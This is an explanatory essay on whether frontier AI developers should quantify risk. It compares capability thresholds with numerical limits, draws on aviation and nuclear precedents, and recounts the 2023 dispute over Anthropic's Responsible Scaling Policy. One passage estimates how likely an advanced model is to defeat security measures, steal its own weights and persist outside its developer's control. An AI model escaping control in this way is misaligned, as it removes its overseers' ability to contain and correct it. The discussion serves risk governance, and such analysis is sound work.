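# Quantitative risk management versus qualitative safety commitments for frontier AI

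## What it means to quantify the risk of an AI model

Quantitative risk management for frontier AI means estimating in numbers how likely an AI model is to cause serious harm and how severe that harm would be, and comparing the estimate with a limit set beforehand. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly rely instead on published safety frameworks, in which they explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk and usually describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether developers should move towards numerical estimates.

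The disagreement concerns the decision to release a model that, even after testing and added safeguards, has some chance of contributing to a disaster. A developer that releases the model accepts that chance, whether or not it writes down a figure for it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using instructions from its system.

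### Risk, capability and compute

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for the general public from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also lists the event to which the probability applies as a component of risk. A 1% chance means little unless we know what event it refers to and over what period. The choice of event matters with AI because the chance that someone obtains dangerous instructions from a model is much higher than the chance that the same person then builds a weapon and kills people with it.

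A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. It can be a number, a range or a description in words, and it can be based on historical data, models or expert opinion. A risk threshold, which some writers call a risk tolerance, is a limit set in advance on how much estimated risk is acceptable.

Most safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer requires extra safeguards. A threshold is usually part of an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to have specified safeguards in place, or delay the work, if a model gains a given capability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a chemical weapon. In that case, the safeguards have to cover more than the model's refusals, because anyone who holds the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system) can undo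 the training that makes it refuse, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out.

Capability is only a proxy for risk. Two models that are equally good at finding flaws in software pose quite different risks if one is open only to vetted security researchers and anyone can download the other. Koessler and her co-authors list other factors that matter, such as how many malicious actors there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. A capability threshold that ignores these factors may be too strict or too lax. A company may also unintentionally tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, because its capability thresholds for the two have no common unit.

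Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is a step further from harm than capability is. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and the European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it early. But better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends compute thresholds at best as a first filter for models that need closer study. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise because they are closer to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

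The compromise still requires developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that developers typically apply in sequence. They first test whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they ask whether the safeguards make it safe enough to deploy or to train further. To answer that, a company must judge how much risk may remain, and it can state that judgement in numbers or in words.

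### One limit in three forms

The following three limits are invented examples. They all concern the same harm, a costly cyberattack that would not have happened without the model.

| Form | Invented limit |
|---|---|
| Qualitative | We will release the model only if the risk that it enables a severe cyberattack is low. |
| Semi-quantitative | We will release the model only if we place the probability that it enables a cyberattack costing $100 million to $1 billion, within a year of release, in the band from 0.1% to 1% or in a lower band. |
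| Quantitative | We will release the model only if we estimate the probability that it enables a cyberattack costing $500 million or more, within a year of release, at no more than 0.5%. |

With the qualitative limit, an outsider can check that the company made a judgement before release and, if it keeps good records, who made it. It is much harder to show that the company broke its promise, because one reader may take "low" to mean one chance in ten thousand and another to mean one in fifty, and the company can adopt either reading after seeing the test results.

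The bands narrow this freedom. An outsider who has the company's evidence can argue that the estimate belongs in a higher band, and can compare companies that use the same scale. But the risk could still rise ninefold within a band, from 0.11% to 0.99%, without changing the rating.

With a single figure, an outsider can compare the published estimate with the limit and check whether it stays within the limit when an assumption changes. An outsider can also combine the risks from several companies, which can't be done with ratings of "low". If ten developers each release a model with a risk of exactly 0.5%, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack within the year is about 4.9%.

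All of this depends on the company publishing its estimate and the reasoning behind it. Even then, a year without an attack is weak evidence that the estimate is right. If the true probability of an attack that year is 0.5%, the chance of seeing none is 99.5%. If the company was wrong by a factor of ten and the true probability is 5%, the chance is still 95%. Outsiders can examine the argument for the number, but no one could begin to test the number itself without many releases or data on smaller incidents.

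The word "enables" also implies a comparison with a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a fixed baseline, such as the state of the world in a given year, from a marginal one, which counts only what a new model adds to the tools already available. A fixed baseline is consistent but may hold back a careful developer while competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A marginal baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds a little to a total that nobody has approved. For example, a limit of 0.5% marginal risk per release would allow twenty releases to add about 10% in total.

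A commitment can also include a precise number without quantifying risk. For example, a company could promise to add safeguards once a model breaks into a particular simulated network in more than half of its attempts. An outsider with access to the model could check this more easily than any of the limits in the table. But it is still a capability threshold, because it does not specify how much harm the company considers acceptable.

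### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades, though seldom on their own. The US aviation rule is qualitative and requires that a catastrophic failure condition, normally one that destroys the aircraft and kills several people, be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, interprets this phrase as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour for each such condition, not for the aircraft as a whole.

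The figure has a simple history. In the 1960s the British authorities certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

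10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight-hour.

One of the best-known safety limits in engineering thus comes from an observed accident rate and two round assumptions, and the FAA applies it cautiously. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. The agency also considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by flight crew or maintenance staff. This is relevant to AI because many of the harms that worry developers depend on what people choose to do with a model.

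British nuclear regulation works with bands. For a member of the public, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives these boundaries for the risk of death:

- above 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk is unacceptable;
- below 1 in 1,000,000 a year, it is broadly acceptable;
- between the two it is tolerable, on condition that the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

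The upper boundary for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year. Risks in the middle band must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means an operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE deliberately chose the word "tolerable" rather than "acceptable", because accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, but keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

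The nuclear numbers have no legal force of their own. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the bands to decide where to concentrate. ONR (2026) made this clearer in its July consultation by proposing to rename its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators". It also proposed to treat the lower boundary as the point where inspectors stop asking for improvements, rather than as a goal for operators. The same draft has a separate indicator for accidents that kill a hundred people or more, with an upper boundary of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower one of 1 in 10 million. This indicator is closer to what AI developers worry about than the risk to one individual, because it covers single events that kill many people.

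Both industries therefore use numbers alongside verbal rules and engineering judgement. AI developers who wanted to do the same would lack an accident record like the one the Concorde calculation started from. The Frontier Model Forum cites this lack as a main reason why risk thresholds are hard to apply to AI, along with new kinds of failure and the difficulty of modelling how technology and society interact.

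### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments have asked AI companies for thresholds without requiring them to be either quantitative or qualitative. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

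The signatories could define their thresholds by "model capabilities, estimates of risk", safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they do not specify who should be able to make that assessment, so a threshold that only the company can apply would arguably satisfy them.

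Most companies base their thresholds on capabilities rather than estimates of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify, and that companies have put off specifying details outsiders would need to judge a framework before a risk materialises. It suggests that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account. Companies could fix some of this vague wording by defining capability thresholds more precisely, without estimating risk.

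### Estimating risk, fixing a limit and deciding who fixes it

People debating whether to quantify AI risk often conflate three questions: whether to estimate the risk, whether to set an acceptable level in advance, and who should set it. Someone can, for example, support estimating the risk but oppose setting an acceptable level in advance.

A developer can estimate risk without setting a limit on it. The estimates would still help it see which dangers deserve the most effort, as Koessler and her co-authors acknowledge, but would not oblige it to do anything.

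A company that fixes a risk limit in advance commits itself to staying within it. This makes it harder for the company to respond to an inconvenient estimate by deciding that the risk was acceptable all along, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. A company can also fix a limit in words, so preferring commitments made in advance does not settle whether limits should be numerical. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI take a middle position, in which risk thresholds mainly help to set capability thresholds.

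The same researchers consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit, because the public bears the risk. HSE similarly wrote in 1988 that decisions about whether a risk is tolerable are for the people exposed to it and "not matters for experts alone". *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves and that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. The questionnaire also offered "quantitative" as a desirable quality, but the experts did not generally agree on it.

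Governments have begun to address how much AI risk is tolerable. At the close of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Tolerable risk can come up for debate again even in an industry with established numbers. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that ministers, not individual regulators, define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. In March 2026, the government told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the existing framework.

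Three claims recur in the dispute over AI companies' safety commitments. The first is that numbers make commitments accountable, because outsiders can hold a company to a published risk estimate and a published limit. This would be wrong if companies could change either number whenever it became inconvenient. The second is that ambiguity helps companies avoid harsher regulation, because vague promises reassure lawmakers and are easy to keep. Vague wording alone can't establish this, since a company that honestly doesn't know the risk would also write vaguely, so the evidence has to come from what companies gained by it or what they sought. The third is that numerical commitments are premature, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. Whether this is right depends on how good the estimates are, and on whether a company with the same gaps in its knowledge would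 make better decisions without numbers.

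## The 2023 dispute over Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The company listed the abilities that would require stronger safeguards but did not state how much risk it would accept. Five weeks later, Siméon Campos argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that without such a limit nobody could tell whether the safeguards were good enough. The policy's defenders agreed that it was insufficient, and disagreed with Campos mainly about how it would affect regulation.

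### Safety levels and a promise to pause

Anthropic modelled its commitments on a framework that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was developing with ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, a developer with an RSP specifies which model abilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying its models or making them more capable.

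METR illustrated this with the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would need to keep users from getting this help and thieves from taking the model's weights. If it couldn't keep users from getting the help, it would not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as possible and stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved.

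RSPs were meant to suit people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Developers would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and continue if they didn't, though METR noted that this depended on the tests being accurate enough. METR's statement, as originally worded, presented such measurement as an alternative to arguing about how likely future dangers were. An RSP was therefore partly a way to act without first agreeing on a risk estimate.

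Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens:

- ASL-1 models obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. A program that only plays chess is one example.
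- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic put its own model at the time, Claude 2, at this level.
- ASL-3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.
- ASL-4 had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write one before it trained an ASL-3 model.

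Each level came with containment measures, mainly security against theft, and deployment measures, which controlled how people could use the model. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation adjusted for better methods. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold margin of compute between the warning and the danger.

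Some of the tests were quite precise. For self-copying, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, including writing a simple computer worm controlled by a language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. These numbers define a capability threshold but don't estimate the probability of harm.

If a model reached a threshold before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, update the policy and continue. Otherwise it would wait until the safeguards were in place. The board of directors could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

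### Campos's comparison with ISO 31000

Campos had been helping to write AI standards for about ten months and had studied safety rules in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. Campos started from the principle that risk management means demonstrating that risks are below an acceptable level, so a developer's ignorance of the risks counts against it. Engineers can argue that a nuclear plant is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe because they know how plants work and how they fail. Nobody understood large language models nearly as well.

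He described the usual process in six steps. An organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, reduces them to within that tolerance, monitors them, and reports to the people affected. The organisation sets the tolerance first so that it can tell when it has reduced a risk far enough.

Campos then compared the five components of METR's framework with ISO 31000, a set of general risk management guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization.

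| Component of an RSP | Closest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria: how much risk, and of what type, the organisation may take | A risk threshold with a likelihood, and so a reason to think that models below the capability threshold are safe |
| Protections and evaluation: the necessary safeguards, and tests for warning signs | Risk analysis and evaluation | An analysis of the level of risk, and a systematic search for risks |
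| Response: a pause if safeguards lag | Risk treatment | A way to check that safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level |
| Accountability: outside scrutiny and orderly changes to the policy | Monitoring, review and reporting | Less than elsewhere, though Anthropic planned to publish test results only after deployment |

Anthropic's promise not to deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe" is the clearest example of the third row. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help out of a model. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1% per attempt, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time. Whether 300 failures are enough depends on how low the success rate has to be, and Anthropic could only work that out from a limit on risk.

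However, ISO 31000 is a less demanding standard than the table may suggest. An organisation that follows it chooses its own criteria, and may knowingly accept a risk or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. Campos acknowledged that risk experts from other industries consider the ISO standards extremely weak. He also allowed organisations to describe likelihood in words, as long as each word could refer to a range of probabilities. The comparison therefore supports a demand to state the acceptable risk in advance, on a scale that outsiders can interpret. It doesn't show that the limit must be a single number or that it would be low.

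Anthropic also planned to do some of what Campos wanted. In an appendix, it proposed to work out which attackers might try what, "with what likelihood and consequence", and which new abilities would push the risk past an unacceptable threshold. But it reported fundamental disagreements at every stage, including over how large the current risk was and what increase would matter. Campos objected that the company had chosen its ASL-3 safeguards while it was still studying the biological risks they were meant to control. He doubted that Anthropic would stop for two years and start again if that study produced an alarming number.

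Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version of the policy, described the 2023 document as a commitment to measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This is close to Campos's definition of risk management. In 2023, however, Anthropic had not given an acceptable level of risk that a reader could compare with anything.

### What "unlikely" could mean

Campos's main example was Anthropic's claim that an ASL-3 model did not itself pose a threat of escaping the company's control. Anthropic wrote that such a model was "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" and unlikely to get past even simple security measures meant to stop it stealing its own weights. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He considered the first two alarming and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a probability below 1 in 1,000.

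If ten companies had such models and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be about 65%, 10% and 1% under the three readings.

The sentence also describes two unlikely events, and a model would have to manage both to escape and survive. If the events were independent and each had a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000 each, it would be 1 in a million. They are probably not independent, since a model skilled enough at computing to defeat security measures would also be better at surviving outside. A reader therefore can't tell whether Anthropic thought the chance was closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, or whether it meant the chance per year or over the model's lifetime.

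Campos cared about this because if a company calls an event unlikely and it happens anyway, outsiders can't tell bad risk management from bad luck. If the company had published an estimate of 1 in 1,000, an escape would be evidence that the estimate was too low, because an escape would be a hundred times more likely if the true figure were 1 in 10. Accident-free years reveal little about whether an estimate is right, so a published number helps accountability most after an accident.

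A defender could answer that the sentence was not a commitment. Anthropic used it to explain why its containment measures concentrated on theft, and its obligations would have been the same if it had written "1%". But Anthropic used the same word in the security standard itself, where it promised to make it "unlikely" that non-state attackers, such as terrorists and criminal groups, could steal an ASL-3 model's weights. It also said a stolen model would bring a "significant risk" of catastrophe through misuse. The risk Anthropic was prepared to run is roughly the product of these two probabilities, neither of which it defined.

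Campos found the same problem in an example of a capability threshold from ARC Evals. A model would cross it if, with its help, most people with a life sciences degree could become about as effective at developing biological weapons as specialists with PhDs. He asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could. The capability threshold alone can't answer that, because it doesn't specify how much harm is tolerable.

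*Responsible Scaling*, a later report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites risk tolerances from 0.01% down to 0.00000001% a year and concludes that Anthropic's thresholds "probably exceed" this range. It also notes that some of the thresholds are relative. For ASL-4, for example, Anthropic tentatively compared the risk of misuse with AI to the risk without it. Even 1 in 1,000, the strictest of Campos's three readings, is ten times the highest tolerance cited, although an escape would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe.

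Campos wanted a number but did not believe that the company could justify a reassuring one. He saw that inability as a failure of the policy, but someone who thinks quantification is premature could cite it as a reason not to publish a figure. Anthropic could also have published a wide range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Readers would have learned from it how little the company knew, which they could not learn from "unlikely".

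### Unknown risks and reckless rivals

Campos's second main objection was that neither ARC Evals nor Anthropic had a procedure for finding risks they hadn't thought of. He cited Fukushima, where several things failed together, and Chernobyl, where the engineers had not believed such an accident was possible. He thought RSPs neglected the dangers that could arise when a model combines several abilities. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive. It had concentrated on the dangers it expected first and could reasonably test for.

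Putting numbers on the known risks would not solve this, because a total that leaves out a type of accident is too low, however carefully the company calculated the rest. Such a total may also mislead people more than a verbal judgement would, because it looks complete. Campos therefore treated the search for risks as a separate step before estimation.

He also accused Anthropic of dismissing the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "speculative". This charge is weaker, because Anthropic used the word for its own early guesses about the higher safety levels. It also listed autonomous models that behave "contrary to the intent of their designers" as one of two general sources of catastrophic risk, alongside deliberate misuse.

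The third objection was to what Campos called the "white knight clause". METR worried that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, and suggested that companies write some flexibility into their policies. A company could continue scaling if it believed its rivals posed unacceptably high risks and if it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

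Campos replied that no company thinks of itself as the bad one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would argue that they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He also doubted that informing the authorities would restrain anyone, since a company would need the clause only if governments had already failed to act.

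Anthropic's own exception was narrower, as Campos recognised. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help defend against it. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. When setting its thresholds, it also did not count other companies' language models as part of the normal background risk, because a competitor's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

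This objection applies equally to numerical limits, since a company could attach the same exception to a limit of 0.1% and invoke it just as easily. But if the company published its limit and its estimate, the public would at least learn how much extra risk it was taking, rather than only that scaling was no longer safe, as under METR's version.

### Informal estimates and a proposed panel

Campos asked "some forecasters and AI safety researchers around me" how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction. Their estimates were above 1% a year and as high as 5%, assuming that developers were no better at measuring their models' abilities than in 2023. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 1% would give a cumulative risk of nearly 10%, and 5% would give about 40%.

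These estimates are very weak evidence. Campos did not report how many people he had asked, who they were, how he had worded the question or how they had reached their answers. People who know a critic of AI companies are likely to be more worried than most experts. His respondents were also judging a type of system that Anthropic had defined through placeholder tests and had not yet built. Elsewhere in the post, Campos wrote of a 1% catastrophic risk from ASL-3 systems, again citing experts he had talked to. But Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe starts at thousands of deaths, so a 1% chance of one is a far milder claim than a 1% chance of extinction. At most, the estimates are evidence that some people in his circle did not consider ASL-3 safeguards adequate.

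He did not suggest that anyone should rely on them. He proposed a proper exercise, in which an independent body without conflicts of interest would choose a panel of forecasters, risk management specialists and AI risk experts with a representative range of views. The panel would estimate:

- the annual chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals an ASL-3 system;
- if one of them does, the chance that the system leaks further, or that someone uses it to build biological weapons or for large-scale cyberattacks;
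- the chance of a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 give a warning;
- the annual chance of a catastrophe through misuse.

The organisers would publish their method and results, but might share the answers about theft and its consequences with only a few relevant parties. Campos thought Anthropic might be willing to run a similar exercise internally, but that a public method and independent staff would make a big difference. He offered to help organise the exercise.

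The questions about theft form a simple risk model. In a hypothetical example, one forecaster puts the chance of theft at 10% a year and the chance that it leads to a large-scale attack at 2%, for a combined risk of 0.2% a year. Another chooses 30% and 10%, for a combined risk of 3%. Their totals differ by a factor of fifteen, but a reader can see that they disagree more about what the thieves would do than about security, and can look for evidence on what thieves would do. The panel would still have no data on how often such attacks occur, and Anthropic would still have to set a limit.

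Anthropic did plan to make forecasts before each training run, including how likely the new model was to reach the next safety level. It intended the forecasts to inform its executives and board, and said they were not firm commitments. They were also forecasts of the model's abilities, so they would not have answered the questions on Campos's list.

### The argument over regulation

Campos's sharpest criticism was political. He thought the phrase "responsible scaling" already implied that scaling would continue. He expected companies to promote a weak version of the idea to governments, arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation. Lawmakers would struggle to tell it from an ambitious version, because the two differed in technical details and neither came with a risk estimate. He thought they would probably choose the weak version because it seemed to offer safety without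 sacrifice, and there might not be time to correct the law before AI became much more dangerous.

Campos had also noticed that defenders could answer criticism of a particular company's policy by pointing to the better policies the general framework allowed, or by describing the current policy as a first version to be strengthened later. He asked for an example of an industry that had substantially raised its ambitions within five years. Aviation had raised its ambitions, he wrote, but over decades and after many crashes.

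Akash Wasil, commenting on a defence of RSPs, similarly feared that policymakers would come away with a "misleadingly positive impression". But his remedy was better capability thresholds rather than risk estimates. He wanted companies to name the tests they would run, the scores that would make them stop and the safeguards that would let them resume.

Campos suggested renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He wanted companies to state at the outset that they could not show their policies were sufficient, and to publish separately the rules they thought would be sufficient. His political argument was a prediction in 2023, since he had no example of a lawmaker misled by an RSP and the companies had had little time to mislead anyone.

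Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, replied in a comment under Campos's post. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient but thought this was beside the point, because putting RSPs into law early would make it easier to pass better rules later. He suspected that Campos expected AI to advance too fast for governments to get a second chance. Hubinger expected new opportunities to legislate to keep arising in rapid succession as AI grew in economic importance.

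Hubinger had already defended RSPs as a better way to pursue a pause. He argued that a general call to stop AI development gave companies and governments nothing specific to adopt, whereas an RSP contained conditions for stopping and restarting. He also argued that companies would accept strict conditions more readily if these applied only to future models. Once several companies had made such promises, he wrote, governments could impose them on the rest, and could later require developers of the most dangerous models to show that they understood how those models worked.

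Little of this addresses the demand for likelihoods. Hubinger came closest when he argued that dangerous abilities tend to develop together, so it hardly matters which of them a company tests. If he was right, a company could get a useful warning without modelling every path to disaster, but it still would not know how much risk remained after adding safeguards.

Hubinger's case also depended on reliable tests of what a model can do. He had written that careful engineers could get reliable results if they gave the model extra training to bring out its abilities. A commenter objected that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, and that a model may be far more capable as part of a larger system. Hubinger conceded that his statement was "probably" too strong, though he considered the problem manageable. Anthropic had written in the policy that nobody could yet establish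 a true upper limit on a model's abilities.

Christiano, whose ideas had shaped the policy, took a more cautious position at about the same time. He thought RSPs were useful because they made safeguards urgent and gave outsiders something specific to criticise. He did not think they could replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. Like Hubinger, he expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and he wrote that he would have had serious reservations about them if he had expected the opposite.

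Christiano also agreed with Campos on some points of substance. He called Anthropic's tests extremely rough and wanted later ones to have a clearer relationship to risk. He accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible", and that the name might be wrong. He also gave numerical estimates, writing that a very good RSP might cut the risk by a factor of ten and that the chance of the ASL-3 threshold triggering before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90%. He didn't explain how he reached either figure, but the second is the kind of estimate Campos had found lacking in the policy, and it lets readers consider whether a failure rate of several per cent is good enough.

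METR revised its statement on 26 October, the day after Campos's post, because some readers had worried that METR was presenting RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. In the revision, METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and had not designed RSPs for policymakers. This was part of what Campos had asked for, but METR did not add a risk threshold.

By 2026 both sides had proved partly right. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, which had become a foundation for regulation in California and elsewhere, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A later review of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post, also credits the policy as a likely catalyst, but finds that Anthropic misled the AI safety community about how firmly it had promised to pause. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to remove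 its unilateral commitments, without invoking the emergency exception. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on both the original idea and the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was disappointed by how little interest there was in regulation strong enough to keep risks low. Hubinger, too, now thought it extremely unlikely that RSPs would lead to such regulation. That counts against his 2023 prediction, but it does not confirm that unquantified policies prevented strong regulation, since without them governments might have passed stricter laws or none at all.

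## How nuclear regulation came to use numerical safety goals

Campos used nuclear power as his main example of good risk management, but sceptics of numerical limits on AI draw the opposite lesson from it. US regulators now compare the estimated probability of a reactor accident with published goals, but they took more than thirty years to adopt this practice. At first they licensed reactors without such estimates. The first full estimate appeared in 1975, and within four years the regulator had withdrawn its endorsement of the estimate's summary. They adopted the goals in 1986 and still do not use them alone to decide whether a plant may operate.

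### Licensing without probabilities

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left the agency to work out what that meant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over this task in 1975. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, the early regulators knew too little to calculate how likely an accident was. They instead required plants to protect the public even in the worst accidents they considered credible, under pessimistic assumptions about each. They also relied on defence in depth, several layers of protection so that people stay safe if one fails.

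The rules on where companies could build reactors used the word "credible", which caused the same problem as Anthropic's "unlikely". As late as 1990, the NRC's commissioners noted that their staff sometimes read "credible" as a probability stricter than the agency's own guideline.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated how much damage a reactor accident could do, so that Congress could plan compensation. The study paid little attention to probability because no commercial plant was running yet. Numerical limits were first proposed before anyone could check whether a reactor met them, since no method for estimating a reactor's whole risk existed until 1975. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. In 1973 the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission suggested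 a limit of one serious accident per million years of reactor operation.

### Event trees and fault trees

The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce such an estimate. The historian Thomas Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen proposed to add up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. In its instructions of August 1972, the AEC conceded that existing knowledge "probably will not permit a complete analysis" of rare accidents. About 60 people worked on the estimate for three years, at a cost of about $4 million.

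The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. It was the first full use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the risk of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. Rasmussen's team had no accident record to work from. Commercial reactors of the types they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which is little evidence of how often a rare event happens.

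The team therefore broke the rare accident down into more common failures. A reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, so they could focus on how that might happen.

An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traces what could happen next. The team's simplified example then considers four systems: electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. Each either works or fails, which gives sixteen possible sequences. But the emergency systems need electricity, so the tree doesn't branch further if the power fails, which eliminates about half of the sequences.

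A fault tree traces a system's failure back to its possible causes. For example, the safety systems lose electric power if either the alternating-current supply or the direct-current supply fails. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about the sum, 2 in 1,000. The alternating-current supply fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's own generators fail, so the analyst multiplies their chances of failing. The team continued down to parts such as valves and relays, for which they had failure rates. A typical tree contained about 300 basic causes and 30,000 combinations of them that would disable the system.

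The following sequence from the study ends in a melted core.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 a year |
| The backup system that supplies cooling water then fails | 0.00015 |
| Grid power does not return within about an hour | 0.2 |

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 a year, or about 1 in 170,000.

The team added up the probabilities of such sequences and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They expected most melts to kill no one outside the plant, and put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million.

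### Failures with a shared cause

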